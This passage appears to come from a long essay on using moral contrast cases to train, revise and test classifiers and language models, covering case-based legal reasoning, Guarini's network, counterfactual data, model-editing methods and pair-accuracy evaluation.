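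Rissland also shows how judges search for such cases without a program. In 1985, the US Supreme Court considered whether police needed a warrant to search a motor home. Police normally need one for a house but not for a car, which can be driven away and in which people expect less privacy. The justices asked the lawyers about a mobile home that was connected to water and electricity but still had its wheels, a trailer with nothing to pull it, and a tent beside a motor home. The tent was a particularly good choice because people can take it down and leave quickly. If the ability to leave is what matters, it is hard to see why police could search the motor home without a warrant but not the tent. None of these is a strict contrast case for the motor home, but each separates features that normally occur together.

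Ashley later worked on ethics with Bruce McLaren. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) presents a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of transaction the client needs. In the other, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers that his star player is three months too old.

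The program first matches the reasons in the two cases. Fairness gives both men a reason to speak up, and both would gain something by keeping quiet. The program then looks for anything that makes a shared reason stronger in one case. Fairness counts for more in Victor's case, because clients place great trust in their lawyers. Finally, the program collects the reasons that only one case has, such as Terry's chance to set an example of honesty for the children. The result is a short argument that each man has, in some respects, the stronger reason to tell the truth.

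Five ethicists graded 20 of these texts, along with two by human writers, without knowing which were which. On a scale of 1 to 10, the program's texts averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The human texts scored 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. The size of the gap is very uncertain because there were only two human texts, and two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures. Several ethicists also objected that the program never generated "what if" questions, which would have led it to construct a contrast case.

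A scan of a case base could still use comparisons like these. Victor's and Terry's stories share almost no details, but the program compares only reasons, so it could in principle detect that two very different stories differ in a single morally relevant respect. To make this possible, people had to enter each story by hand as a network of actors, relationships, actions and reasons, and supply about 80 types of relationship and a hierarchy of possible reasons. A later program by McLaren retrieves past cases and principles that bear on a new dilemma, but it too relies on cases that people have prepared.

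Recent programs learn more of this from data. *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, August 2026) tests a classifier that decides cases by citing precedents. People choose the features, but the program learns from the data which outcome each feature favours. A precedent *forces* the same outcome in a new case if every difference between the two makes that outcome more appropriate. For example, suppose judges permitted Jill to kill Jack in self-defence even though a bystander was hurt. If a new case is identical except that nobody else was hurt, the precedent forces the verdict "permissible". If Jill also acts for money in the new case, the precedent does not force that verdict, because an opponent can point to this difference. The program can sometimes counter with another difference that compensates,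 such as many lives being saved.

This kind of reasoning greatly reduces the number of verdicts people must supply. Suppose 7 of the 14 motives and consequences count in favour of an act and 7 count against it, and judges permit a killing with 3 of each. The killing remains permissible if we add any of the 4 missing good features or remove any of the 3 bad ones. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of these changes, including no change, so one verdict settles 128 cases. This only works if every feature always counts in the same direction. If holists are right about features such as illegality, following a precedent may give the wrong verdict in a new context.

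Peters and colleagues tried the classifier on four datasets, none of which contains moral verdicts. One, called COMPAS, records whether convicted criminals in the United States reoffended. One version of the classifier had an accuracy of 67%, compared with 64% for a decision tree, a standard method that classifies cases through a series of tests on their features. But in only 14% of cases did the classifier find arguments for exactly one outcome. In the other 86% it found arguments for both and chose the more common outcome, which is correct about 66% of the time. On the 14%, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 66% for the decision tree.

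Undecided cases may be the most useful for finding contrast pairs. A new verdict adds little if the precedents already determine it, but it can settle many other cases if they don't. The program could therefore present undecided cases for people to judge, each with its nearest precedent and the features in which the two differ. If only one feature differs, the two are a contrast pair. However, most cases in a dataset like COMPAS are undecided, so the program would still need a way to choose among them.

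### Contexts written by language models

All these methods compare cases on a list of features supplied by people, but a language model can work directly from a description in ordinary language. In 2023, Rao and colleagues used models to generate contexts that make an act more or less acceptable, along with the reasons why. For the act "Jill takes Jack's car", a model might generate "he had lent it to her" as a context that makes the act more acceptable and "he needed it to get to hospital" as one that makes it less acceptable.

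This makes the problem less circular because language models have learned from a vast amount of text in which people explain why they approve or disapprove of things. A model can suggest features such as permission and medical need without anyone listing them first. But its suggestions are limited by that text, so we should expect it to miss features that people rarely put into words.

The two contexts above do not form a contrast pair, since one concerns permission and the other need. The model should therefore write each context along with its opposite, such as "he had lent it to her" and "he had not lent it to her", and repeat the rest of the story word for word. Somebody still has to check each pair for a hidden second difference. For example, "he had refused to lend it to her" adds a refusal to the lack of permission.

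Models also write many contexts that are irrelevant, repetitive or impossible, so researchers filter the output. A simple program can remove duplicates and contexts that reveal the verdict with words such as "justifiably". To catch subtler faults, Rao and colleagues used a *critic*, a second model trained on people's judgments of earlier output. People can then check a sample of the rest.

A critic can cause the same problem that a boundary search does. Suppose it keeps a context only if it predicts that the context will change people's verdict. If the critic has never learned that self-defence matters, it will discard every context about self-defence. The remaining pairs will look good, because people will agree with nearly all of the critic's predictions about them, but they will only teach distinctions that the critic already makes. To detect this, people should also judge a random sample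 of the contexts the critic rejects.

A pair needs two good contexts, so if people would reject 10% of the contexts that a model writes, and the errors are independent, 19% of pairs will contain at least one bad context. It isn't safe to let a model supply the verdicts either, since GPT-4o-mini would have recorded the two versions of the beard scenario as a matching pair. Newer models may well do better, but if the same model writes a pair and supplies its verdicts, nothing will reveal a distinction that it fails to make.

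### Starting from the verdicts

Another way to approach the circle is to collect verdicts first and then look for the relevant features. The research project Machine Ethics, for example, first establishes cases on which people generally agree, then determines which of their features are ethically relevant, and finally derives a principle that balances the corresponding duties.

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, December 2025) does this with a language model. The team wrote 300 short scenarios with the help of GPT-4, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone, and lying out of self-interest. They asked 101 people to respond to 50 scenarios each with "blame", "neutral" or "support", so about 17 people judged each scenario.

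Their program then sorts the scenarios for each action into groups with similar responses, without using anything else about the scenarios. It measures the difference between a scenario's responses *P* and a group's average responses *Q* with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

D(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*r*) log(*P*(*r*)/*Q*(*r*)),

where the sum is over the three possible responses *r*. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the closest group has a divergence below 0.12, the scenario joins it, and otherwise it starts a new group. The program also merges groups that become too similar.

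For example, one scenario is "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." Of the people who judged it, 18% blamed the farmer, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. The program assigned this scenario to a group whose averages are 8%, 33% and 59%. The divergence, calculated with natural logarithms, is about 0.06, well within the limit.

A divergence of that size could easily be due to chance. If 17 people respond independently and the group's averages are exactly right, the expected divergence is also about 0.06, and the divergence will exceed 0.12 in roughly one scenario in eight. Morlat and colleagues chose the limit using artificial samples of 1,000 responses each, where chance matters much less. Some of the boundaries between their groups may therefore be due to which people happened to respond.

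Once the scenarios are in groups, a language model reads them and, for each group, names five features that its scenarios share and other groups lack. The instructions forbid moral terms, so the model can't answer "unjustified". With five groups, this gives 25 features for an action. The model then marks each feature as present or absent in every scenario, and a separate program learns how much weight to give each one. To predict the verdict on a scenario, the program finds the group that best fits the scenario's features and returns that group's most common response.

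Morlat and colleagues report that the method agrees with the majority of people about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that judge the scenarios directly. The 30% is an average over three fairly small models, and it seems low partly because one of them often gave none of the three permitted answers. Qwen 80B, the largest, always gave a permitted answer. It agreed with the majority in 44% to 46% of scenarios on its own, depending on the wording of the question, and in 57% to 63% with the method.

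The results for single actions vary much more. The last column of the table shows the results after Morlat and colleagues replaced the model's features with those they had deliberately varied when writing the scenarios.

| Agreement with the majority | Qwen 80B alone | With the model's features | With the writers' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% | 90% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% | 44% |
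| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% | 74% |
| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% | 94% |
| Lying to support someone | 56–60% | 30–40% | 32% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% | 20% |

For protest and both kinds of lying, Qwen did better on its own. The comparison between the last two columns is more relevant to the circle. For illegal protest, the features that the writers listed in advance predicted the verdicts far better than the features that a model listed after seeing them, but for killing to protect they did far worse.

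That advantage may be smaller than it looks. Morlat and colleagues tested the method on scenarios they hadn't used to learn the weights, but they appear to have given the model all the scenarios, already grouped by people's responses, when it named the features. Some of the features for stealing, such as "firewood from neighbor" and "fruit from stall", are so specific that they may describe only a scenario or two. A feature like that can help a program recognise a scenario without explaining why people blame the thief.

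The model also makes mistakes when it marks which features are present. One scenario says only that a father steals food to feed his starving children, but the model marks it as theft from neighbours, warehouses, a fruit stall and a cafeteria, during a disaster. A scan for contrast pairs that relied on these entries would compare stories on features they don't have.

The study partly solves the central difficulty by obtaining a list of candidate features from verdicts alone, so nobody has to know beforehand what is relevant. But the groups differ in many ways at once, and the program never compares two scenarios that differ in only one feature. In the euthanasia data, for instance, scenarios with explicit consent tend to fall into a group that people support. People may support them because of the consent, or because the patients who consent are also more seriously ill.

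A contrast pair can separate these explanations. Someone could take a euthanasia scenario in which the patient consents, change only the consent, and collect verdicts on the new version. Testing all 25 candidate features for an action would take 25 edited scenarios, each with its own group of judges. Morlat and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask people for verdicts where it is uncertain or where people disagree. The candidates would still come from the scenarios that somebody chose to write. If none of the 50 killing scenarios specifies whether the killer could have escaped, that feature will not be among the 25, however much it would affect people's verdicts.

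## Revising a classifier with a contrast pair

Suppose Anna thinks that Jill may disconnect herself from Jack, who will die without the use of her kidneys, but may not kill him to escape the same burden. A friend objects that the two cases are too alike to deserve different verdicts. Anna has three options:

1. Change the first verdict and condemn both acts.
2. Change the second verdict and permit both acts.
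3. Keep both verdicts and name a difference that justifies them.

Guarini thinks it would be incoherent for Anna to admit the cases are similar and then do none of these. She would owe her friend an explanation, even though she wouldn't be contradicting herself, since her two verdicts concern different acts. Two people could each give an explanation and still disagree, because one may think the difference between killing and letting die outweighs the similarities while the other thinks it doesn't. So coherence requires Anna to answer the objection, but it doesn't determine which option she should take.

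If Anna's verdicts are the training labels of a classifier, the first two options mean changing a label and retraining. The third keeps both labels, but it works only if the classifier's features include the difference she names. If they recorded only that Jack dies and Jill goes free, the two cases would be the same input with targets of 1 and −1. Training would pull the sum equally towards both targets and leave it near zero, so Anna would have to add the missing feature before retraining.

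### Which verdict to change

Campbell and Kumar call the process of resolving such conflicts *moral consistency reasoning*. On their account, people deliberate to look for a relevant difference between the cases, but the process also involves quick emotional responses, which may change along with the verdict. Campbell and Kumar also attribute order effects to people's efforts to be consistent.

In *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, Paulo (2019) draws on their model because he thinks most philosophers who reason from cases don't explain how they resolve inconsistencies or how they get from cases to principles. In his approach, an intuition about a case is a *defeasible* reason to believe its content, meaning that other considerations can override it.

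If both of Anna's verdicts are evidence, she should usually give up the one she trusts less. But the third option complicates this, because both verdicts may be right. Suppose that, taking each case by itself, she is 95% sure of the first verdict and 70% sure of the second. Suppose also that, before considering her reactions, she gave only a 10% chance to two such similar cases deserving different verdicts. If the reactions are independent, the possibilities have these weights:

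| Possibility | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts are right | 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.0665 | 19% |
| Only the first is wrong | 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.0315 | 9% |
| Only the second is wrong | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2565 | 72% |
| Both are wrong | 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0015 | under 1% |

Anna should probably permit both acts. If she had started with a 50% chance that the cases deserve different verdicts, there would be about a 67% chance that both her verdicts are right, and she should keep them. If she starts at 30%, keeping her verdicts and permitting both acts are equally likely to be correct. Someone who already accepts Foot's verdicts on the two rescues will start higher than someone who accepts Rachels's argument, so they can reasonably respond to the same pair differently.

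Some evidence suggests that one case can change a general moral belief. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) ran two experiments with a utilitarian principle that their participants strongly endorsed. After considering a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority of people think maximising utility would be inappropriate, participants endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted for several hours.

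These participants had a firm verdict that conflicted with a principle, and they came to endorse the principle less strongly. Anna's pair has two verdicts, and neither may be that firm. A person can also lose confidence in a principle such as "save the most lives" without repairing it, because they may not be able to say when it fails. Somebody who relabels training cases needs to know when it fails, because the same exception may apply to many of them.

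### Guarini on contrast cases

Guarini came to the contrast case method through the dispute about particularism. In the 2005 paper where he discussed it, he concluded that particularists may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of moral principles. A year later, in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, he distinguished classifying cases from reclassifying them. A network might classify many cases without using any explicit principle, but he argued that principles best explain how we reclassify cases.

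Revising a classifier might require principles even though classifying cases doesn't. If Anna names killing as the difference between her two cases, she has to claim that killing counts against an act, which is a contributory standard. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini requires such a standard to be *surveyable*, meaning short and simple enough for people to use as a premise when they reason about what to do. A list of 10,000 exceptions might fit every verdict, but Anna couldn't offer it to her friend as an explanation.

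In his *Topoi* article, Guarini uses contrasting cases to argue that killing can still count against an act that is permissible overall. A large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, with many people trapped behind him. To escape, they must kill him in the first case, gravely wound him in the second, and just ask him to exert himself a little in the third. Someone might permit all three acts, but the first case is morally more like the second than the third. Guarini thinks the best explanation is that killing and wounding both count against an act, and that the lives saved outweigh them. If saving lives cancelled the objection to killing altogether, it would be hard to explain why the first case is so unlike the third.

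A holist could answer that the first two cases resemble each other because something terrible happens to the man in both, and that we can regret this without treating it as a reason against the act. Either way, two labels would not show how the cases differ, as in Hill's gas leak example.

### The Moral Case Classifier

The network in Guarini's 2013 papers, the *Moral Case Classifier*, has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit, each of which holds a number. Guarini represents every phrase, such as "Jill", "kills" or "in self-defence", as a list of eight numbers and feeds the phrases in one at a time. After each phrase, the network copies the values of the hidden units to the context units, which act as its memory of the case so far. If *x*(*t*) is the current phrase and *h*(*t* − 1) is the stored copy, the new hidden values are

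*h*(*t*) = *f*(*Wx*(*t*) + *Uh*(*t* − 1)),

where *W* and *U* contain weights and *f* is a fixed function. A further set of weights turns the hidden values into the output, which has the same targets as before, 1 and −1. Guarini couldn't get the network to train reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units.

He used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Each case names an agent, an action and a victim, usually followed by one or more motives or consequences. Every training case has at least one, but some test cases have none.

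Guarini compared two ways to train such networks. In *straight training*, the target stays at zero until the network has received the whole case. In *subcase training*, the network also has to classify the case while still receiving it. For instance, the target might be −1 after "Jill kills Jack" and change to 1 after "in self-defence". Subcase training was always faster, and it trained some networks that straight training couldn't.

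Subcase training resembles training on contrast pairs. Two successive stages of a case differ by one phrase, so when the target changes, the new phrase must be responsible. This may be why subcase training works so well. But a simpler explanation is that the network receives each correction soon after the relevant phrase and doesn't have to carry the information through to the end of the case. Guarini's comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

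Feeding in phrases one at a time can also make their order affect the classification, as it does for human judges. *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko, 2016) compares a network that is subject to order effects with one that isn't. The first had advantages in learning and coped better with noise, so removing order effects may mean losing these advantages. A trainer who keeps a network with order effects has another reason to present the facts of both cases in the same order.

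### A killing that resembles the permissible cases

Guarini taught the network the pair from the dispute about Thomson's violinist using four permissible cases of letting someone die to escape an imposed burden and four impermissible cases of killing to escape one. The network then gave the intended verdict on all 66 test cases, 33 of each kind, so it had learned the distinction from only eight examples, though within a small and artificial vocabulary.

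Guarini then tested what each feature contributes. When he gave the network a killing with no motive or consequence, it returned "impermissible". When he replaced the action with a meaningless list of numbers and kept the freedom from a burden, it returned "permissible". This suggests that killing counts against an act, that freedom counts in its favour, and that killing outweighs freedom when both are present. The first result would be less impressive if subcase training had already given the network a target after "Jill kills Jack". Guarini says only that he never trained it directly on such cases.

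This procedure is a version of the *isolation test*, in which we consider a feature on its own to see whether it counts for or against an act. Dancy objects that the test makes no sense, because some features count only under certain conditions. Breaking a promise doesn't count against Jill if she couldn't have kept it, so we can't ignore whether she could. Guarini replies that we can remove the other reasons for and against the act while leaving such conditions in place. He acknowledges that this works only if no feature is both a reason and a condition on another reason.

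In one of the killing cases, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this case as impermissible, as intended. But when Guarini examined the 24 hidden values for each case, he found that this one lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

He measured closeness by *Mahalanobis distance*. If μ is the average of a group of cases and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how the cases spread out in different directions, the distance of a case *x* from the group is

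D(*x*) = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

With only one hidden unit, this would be the number of standard deviations between the case and the group's average.

Guarini explains the result by what each of the network's two stages does. The weights leading into the hidden units let the reasons in favour of the act outweigh the killing. The weights leading out of them keep each feature counting in the same direction but change how much it counts, so that the killing outweighs those reasons in the verdict. He argues that this is hard to reconcile with an extreme form of holism, on which "killing to be free of a burden" contributes as an indivisible whole. If the whole had no parts that count in different directions, we couldn't explain why the case lies so close to cases with the opposite verdict.

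The distance should be interpreted with some caution because it depends on how widely each group is spread. Suppose that, on a single hidden unit, the impermissible cases average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the permissible cases average −2 with a standard deviation of 2. A case at 1 is then two standard deviations from the impermissible average but only 1.5 from the permissible one. It counts as closer to the permissible cases, although in ordinary distance it is three times as far from their average as from the impermissible one. Guarini accepts that another measure may turn out to be better.

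Guarini suggests that cases like this could help explain which verdicts people are open to changing. Someone who condemns abortion after rape may be surprised by how persuasive the violinist example is, perhaps because the two cases already seemed alike to her in a way she couldn't put into words. A trainer could use the same idea to choose verdicts for review, by listing the cases that lie closer to the group with the opposite verdict than to their own. But the list wouldn't show that those verdicts are wrong. The killing case lies where it does because he trained the network on many permissible cases with the same benefits to the agent, and people might have good reason to treat killing differently.

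The network also can't choose among Anna's three options. It classifies cases but doesn't represent its reasons or offer them to anyone. Guarini thinks another process could conceivably read the hidden values and reason with them, but in his account of how someone revises a verdict, a person does the reasoning.

If Anna chose to permit the killing, changing one label wouldn't be enough. Four training cases combine killing with freedom from a burden, and the other three would still train the network to classify it as impermissible. She would have to decide which of those three her new reason covers and relabel them, along with the corresponding test cases.

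### How far to look

Guarini argues that Anna can't check every other verdict before she revises one, and that she doesn't need to. With 100 cases, there are 100³, or a million, statements of the form "case 1 is more similar to case 2 than to case 3" (970,200 if the three cases must all be different). One way to check whether these statements are consistent is to go through every combination of true and false, but a million statements have 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Even 100 statements have about 10³⁰ combinations, and only about 10¹⁷ seconds have passed since the universe began.

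This overstates the difficulty for a computer. Each statement says that one pair of cases is more alike than another, so a set of statements is inconsistent only if they form a loop, as when pair A is more alike than pair B, B than C, and C than A. The 100 cases form just 4,950 pairs, and a standard program can check for loops among them in seconds. But no person could read a million comparisons, and Guarini's conclusion is mainly about what people can consciously reason with.

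His second argument applies whatever the size of the calculation. Suppose a program adds a disputed case to a collection, first with one verdict and then with the other, and reports that the first version is more coherent overall. That result wouldn't help anyone understand why the act is permissible. It would help to learn that the case shares important features with a settled one, and that the apparent differences between them don't matter.

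Guarini therefore defends *local* revision, in which people compare a disputed case with a few others they can survey in a single argument. Suppose two lawyers cite equally similar precedents that courts decided in opposite ways. One may win by showing that her proposal fits a wider range of past decisions, provided the court can survey that range. Any case might be relevant to some dispute, but that doesn't mean every case is relevant to a particular dispute.

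People can revise their verdicts on a few cases without changing the rest, but retraining a network changes weights that it uses for every case. Anna might reconsider five cases, retrain the program, and change its verdicts on 50.

### Adding the pair to the training data

The simplest way to revise a present-day classifier is to add both cases to its training data with the correct labels and continue training. Two new cases have little influence among 10,000 others, so trainers usually need many pairs that show the same distinction in different settings.

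Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) tested this on a large scale in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They had online workers reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A recurrent network trained only on the original reviews classified about 79% of the original test reviews correctly but only about 56% of the edited ones. After training on both kinds, it classified about 82% of the originals and 92% of the edited reviews correctly.

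The edited test reviews, however, came from workers who had followed the same instructions, so the network may partly have learned how those workers edit. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) later trained models on edited sentence pairs to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on data from other sources. The models generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of unedited data, and some were less robust.

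Joshi and He (2022) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that edited pairs teach a model to use the features that the editors changed. But the pairs can also prevent the model from learning other useful features that the editors left alone, and can strengthen misleading patterns already in the data.

The simple classifier shows how this could happen with moral cases. If every pair is about self-defence, the corrections from a pair's two cases largely cancel out on the features they share. The classifier learns to rely on self-defence, but little in the pairs teaches it to give weight to other features, such as saving a crowd from a bomb. If every editor also writes the words "in self-defence", a classifier that reads text may learn the phrase and fail to recognise self-defence in "while he was strangling her". To prevent this, editors should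 vary the wording and setting, write pairs about other features, and keep plenty of ordinary cases in the training data.

These studies used older models and non-moral labels. They are a good reason to write the pairs carefully, but they didn't measure how much moral pairs would improve a current language model.

### Training on the difference in scores

Adding two labelled cases doesn't tell the program that they belong together. A trainer can supply this information by adding a *loss*, a number that training tries to reduce, which depends on the difference between the two scores. For a permissible case *a* and an impermissible case *b*, a common choice is

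loss = log(1 + e^(−(score(*a*) − score(*b*)))).

It is large when *b* scores higher than *a* and approaches zero as *a* pulls ahead.

For a classifier that adds up weights, the features that the two cases share don't affect this loss. The earlier classifier has weights of (0, −1, 0) for the constant, killing and self-defence. With steps of size 1, the weight on self-defence rises to 0.50, then 0.88, then 1.17, while the other two weights don't change. After three steps, Jill's killing in self-defence scores 0.17 and is classified as permissible, and her other killing still scores −1. This loss avoids a side effect of logistic regression, which at first also raised the score of the plain killing.

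But the loss on the difference only trains the program to rank the two cases correctly. Suppose the weight on killing had started at −5. Once the weight on self-defence reaches 3, each further step adds less than 0.05 to it, although the killing in self-defence still scores −2. The program then ranks the two killings correctly but classifies both as wrong. Trainers should therefore combine this loss with the usual loss on each verdict.

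For a matching pair, the penalty can instead be the square of the difference between the two scores. This would push a classifier to give the same score when Jack and Jill swap names, whatever that score is.

In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) use the difference between paired cases as a training signal. They calculate which small change to an input would most affect the model's output, and penalise the model if this change doesn't point from one case towards the other. They report better performance on test data that differ from the training data. For a moral pair, the method would push the model to rely on whatever separates the two descriptions, so a hidden second difference between them would do at least as much harm as in ordinary training.

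### Editing the model directly

Trainers can also try to change a single judgment in a finished model. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tests how well this works. Its dataset contains over 1,200 edits, divided among four ethical theories: deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. Each edit replaces one word or short phrase with another. For example, after one edit, the model should say that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". Ripa and Davies chose implausible targets because a method that can move a model away from a common judgment should also be able to make the changes people want.

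They compared five methods, mainly on GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019:

- *Fine-tuning* continues ordinary training, here on one layer of the model.
- *LoRA* leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, which people can later remove.
- *ROME* makes a narrowly targeted change to the weights of one layer.
- *SERAC* stores the edits separately and trains a program to decide whether an input falls within their scope. If it does, a second model answers.
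- *IKE* changes no weights and puts examples of the new judgment into the prompt.

The table gives their averages for about 1,200 specific actions. The first three columns show how often the model gave the new judgment on the edited statement, with the action reworded, and with the verb reworded (such as "showcases" for "demonstrates"). The last column shows how much the edit changed probabilities on ten neighbouring statements, where the old judgment should still hold.

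| Method | Edited statement | Action reworded | Verb reworded | Change on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

Four of the methods nearly always changed the model's response to the edited statement, but this is weak evidence that the model had adopted a new judgment. ROME's edits carried over to only 27% of the statements with a reworded action. Ripa and Davies think this is because they tied each edit to the exact phrase for the action. They also suggest that LoRA's success may mean that models store moral judgments in a more distributed way than facts. The experiment only weakly supports this, since their explanation of ROME's failure has nothing to do with morality.

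The low figures for neighbouring statements do not rule out large side effects. Ripa and Davies first checked whether the model's answers on these statements stayed the same, but every method scored the same, so they switched to the average change in probability. Language models spread probability over tens of thousands of words, so a small absolute change can be a large relative one. If an edit cut the probability of "irresponsibility" from 0.002 to 0.0002, the word would be ten times less likely, but the change would be only 0.0018. Ripa and Davies call their test of side effects limited.

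Some of the edits also don't reverse a moral judgment. One changes "funding wildlife conservation protects biodiversity" to "funding wildlife conservation protects tourism," and both can be true. In their 2024 research, Ripa and Davies tried only one larger model, Llama-2-7b, with one method. How well current models would respond to such edits is an open question.

The contrast case would be the best neighbour for testing a moral edit, because it is the case most likely to change by mistake. For example, the simple classifier has weights (0, −1, 0), so Jill's killing in self-defence, (1, 1, 1), scores −1. To raise this score to 1 with the smallest change to the weights, measured by the sum of the squared changes, we add 2/3 to each weight, which gives (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The killing in self-defence now scores 1, but the plain killing, (1, 1, 0), has gone from −1 to 1/3, so the edit has made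 both killings permissible.

If we also require the plain killing to keep its score of −1, the changes to the weights on the constant and on killing must cancel out. The smallest change that meets both requirements adds 2 to the weight on self-defence and leaves the other weights unchanged, which gives (0, −1, 2). If we made the smallest change that corrects the self-defence case alone, the classifier would get the plain killing wrong. *AlphaEdit* (Fang et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to factual edits of language models, restricting each edit to directions that should leave a body of preserved knowledge unaffected.

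A contrast pair can also change a model's answers without changing its weights. Researchers run the model on both descriptions, subtract one set of activations from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it processes a new case. A positive multiple pushes the model towards one verdict and a negative multiple towards the other. This method is quick and easy to undo, but the added difference reflects every way the two descriptions differ. Unless something limits when it is applied, it also affects cases unrelated to the pair.

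### Damage to other verdicts

To detect damage, trainers should record the classifier's verdicts on a fixed set of cases before the revision and compare them with its verdicts afterwards. A revision that corrects 20 verdicts out of 1,000 and breaks 20 others leaves overall accuracy unchanged, so trainers should count the corrected and broken verdicts separately and read the broken ones.

The collection should include cases where an overcorrection is likely. After a revision about self-defence, examples would be a killing after the attacker has fled, a killing out of revenge for an old attack, and a theft by someone who happens to have been attacked that day. Recording scores alongside verdicts also helps. If the probability that plain killing is permissible rises from 0.05 to 0.45, the verdict stays the same, but the next revision may well change it.

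There are several ways to limit the damage. Trainers can mix old cases with the new pairs, take smaller steps, and stop as soon as the classifier gets the pairs right. They can also penalise any change in the scores of a set of protected cases *c*:

total loss = loss on the pairs + λ Σ (new score(*c*) − old score(*c*))².

A larger λ protects the old scores more strongly but makes the new distinction harder to learn. Training with removable weights, as in LoRA, can still cause damage, but removing those weights easily restores the original classifier.

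SERAC had almost no effect on neighbouring statements because it used the second model only for inputs it classified as within the scope of an edit. With a contrast pair, the program that checks the scope has to send Jill's killing in self-defence to the second model and her other killing to the original one, so it must already be able to make the distinction that the original model lacks.

Any method that protects old verdicts can also protect old mistakes. A classifier that mistakenly classifies Jill's killing in self-defence as wrong probably makes the same mistake about most other killings in self-defence. If the protected cases include those killings with their old scores, the penalty will work against the revision. Before retraining, somebody has to remove or relabel the protected cases to which the new reason applies.

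## Testing whether the distinction has been learned

Suppose trainers have used Jill's two killings to revise a classifier, and it now gets both right. It may have learned that self-defence can justify killing, or it may have memorised the two descriptions. To find out, the trainers need to test it on contrast pairs it hasn't seen and measure its *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs in which it judges both cases correctly.

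### Counting pairs instead of cases

On a set of diverging pairs, a classifier that ignores the differing feature gets exactly one case in each pair right, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is zero. A classifier that labels each case by coin toss also has an accuracy of about 50%, but its pair accuracy is about 25%.

There are three possible results on a diverging pair. The classifier can get both cases right, give them the same verdict and get one right, or get both wrong, which means that it distinguishes them in the wrong direction. If the shares of pairs with these results are *P*, *S* and *R*, then

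accuracy = *P* + *S*/2.

Suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy on 100 diverging pairs, so it has made 20 mistakes on 200 cases. If every mistake is in a different pair, 20 pairs contain a mistake and pair accuracy is 80%. If the mistakes fall two to a pair, only 10 pairs contain one and pair accuracy is 90%. The range is much wider for a weaker classifier with 60% accuracy, whose pair accuracy could be anything from 20% to 60%.

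*S* and *R* are worth reporting as well as *P*. A high *S* means the classifier is missing the feature. A high *R* means either that the classifier responds to something in the pair but classifies the cases wrongly, or that somebody has swapped the labels.

A weaker test counts a pair as correct if the permissible case gets the higher score. This is convenient for language models, which assign probabilities to possible answers, but a classifier can rank Jill's two killings correctly and still label both impermissible. Random guessing would pass this test on about half the pairs, so a ranking score of 60% is much less impressive than a pair accuracy of 60%.

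### A test procedure

A reasonable test of whether a classifier has learned a distinction has five steps:

1. Hold out whole pairs from training.
2. Include contexts and wordings that did not occur in training.
3. Add matching pairs.
4. Add edits of the same size that have no moral relevance.
5. Score each kind of pair separately, before and after the revision.

If one case of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a classifier that relies on overall resemblance will give the test case the training case's label. It will be wrong if the two cases have different labels and right if they have the same one, and we can't determine from either result whether it uses the feature. When a writer has made several pairs from one story, all of them should be on the same side of the split.

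The table shows why the other kinds of pair are needed. In the first two pairs, only the first killing is permissible. In the last two, both killings are impermissible.

| Pair | Condemns every killing | Looks for the word "self-defence" | Permits the first case and condemns the second | Has learned the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence / Jill kills Jack | wrong | right | right | right |
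| Jill kills Jack while he is strangling her / while he is greeting her | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Jill kills Jack for money after a class in self-defence / after a class in French | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Jill kills Jack for money on a Tuesday / on a Friday | right | right | wrong | right |

Each of the three bad classifiers gets two of the four pairs right, so an average over all the pairs would not tell them apart, but the separate scores do. A language model could behave like the third classifier if it sees both cases in one prompt and the permissible one always comes first. Trainers should therefore shuffle the order, and preferably show one case at a time.

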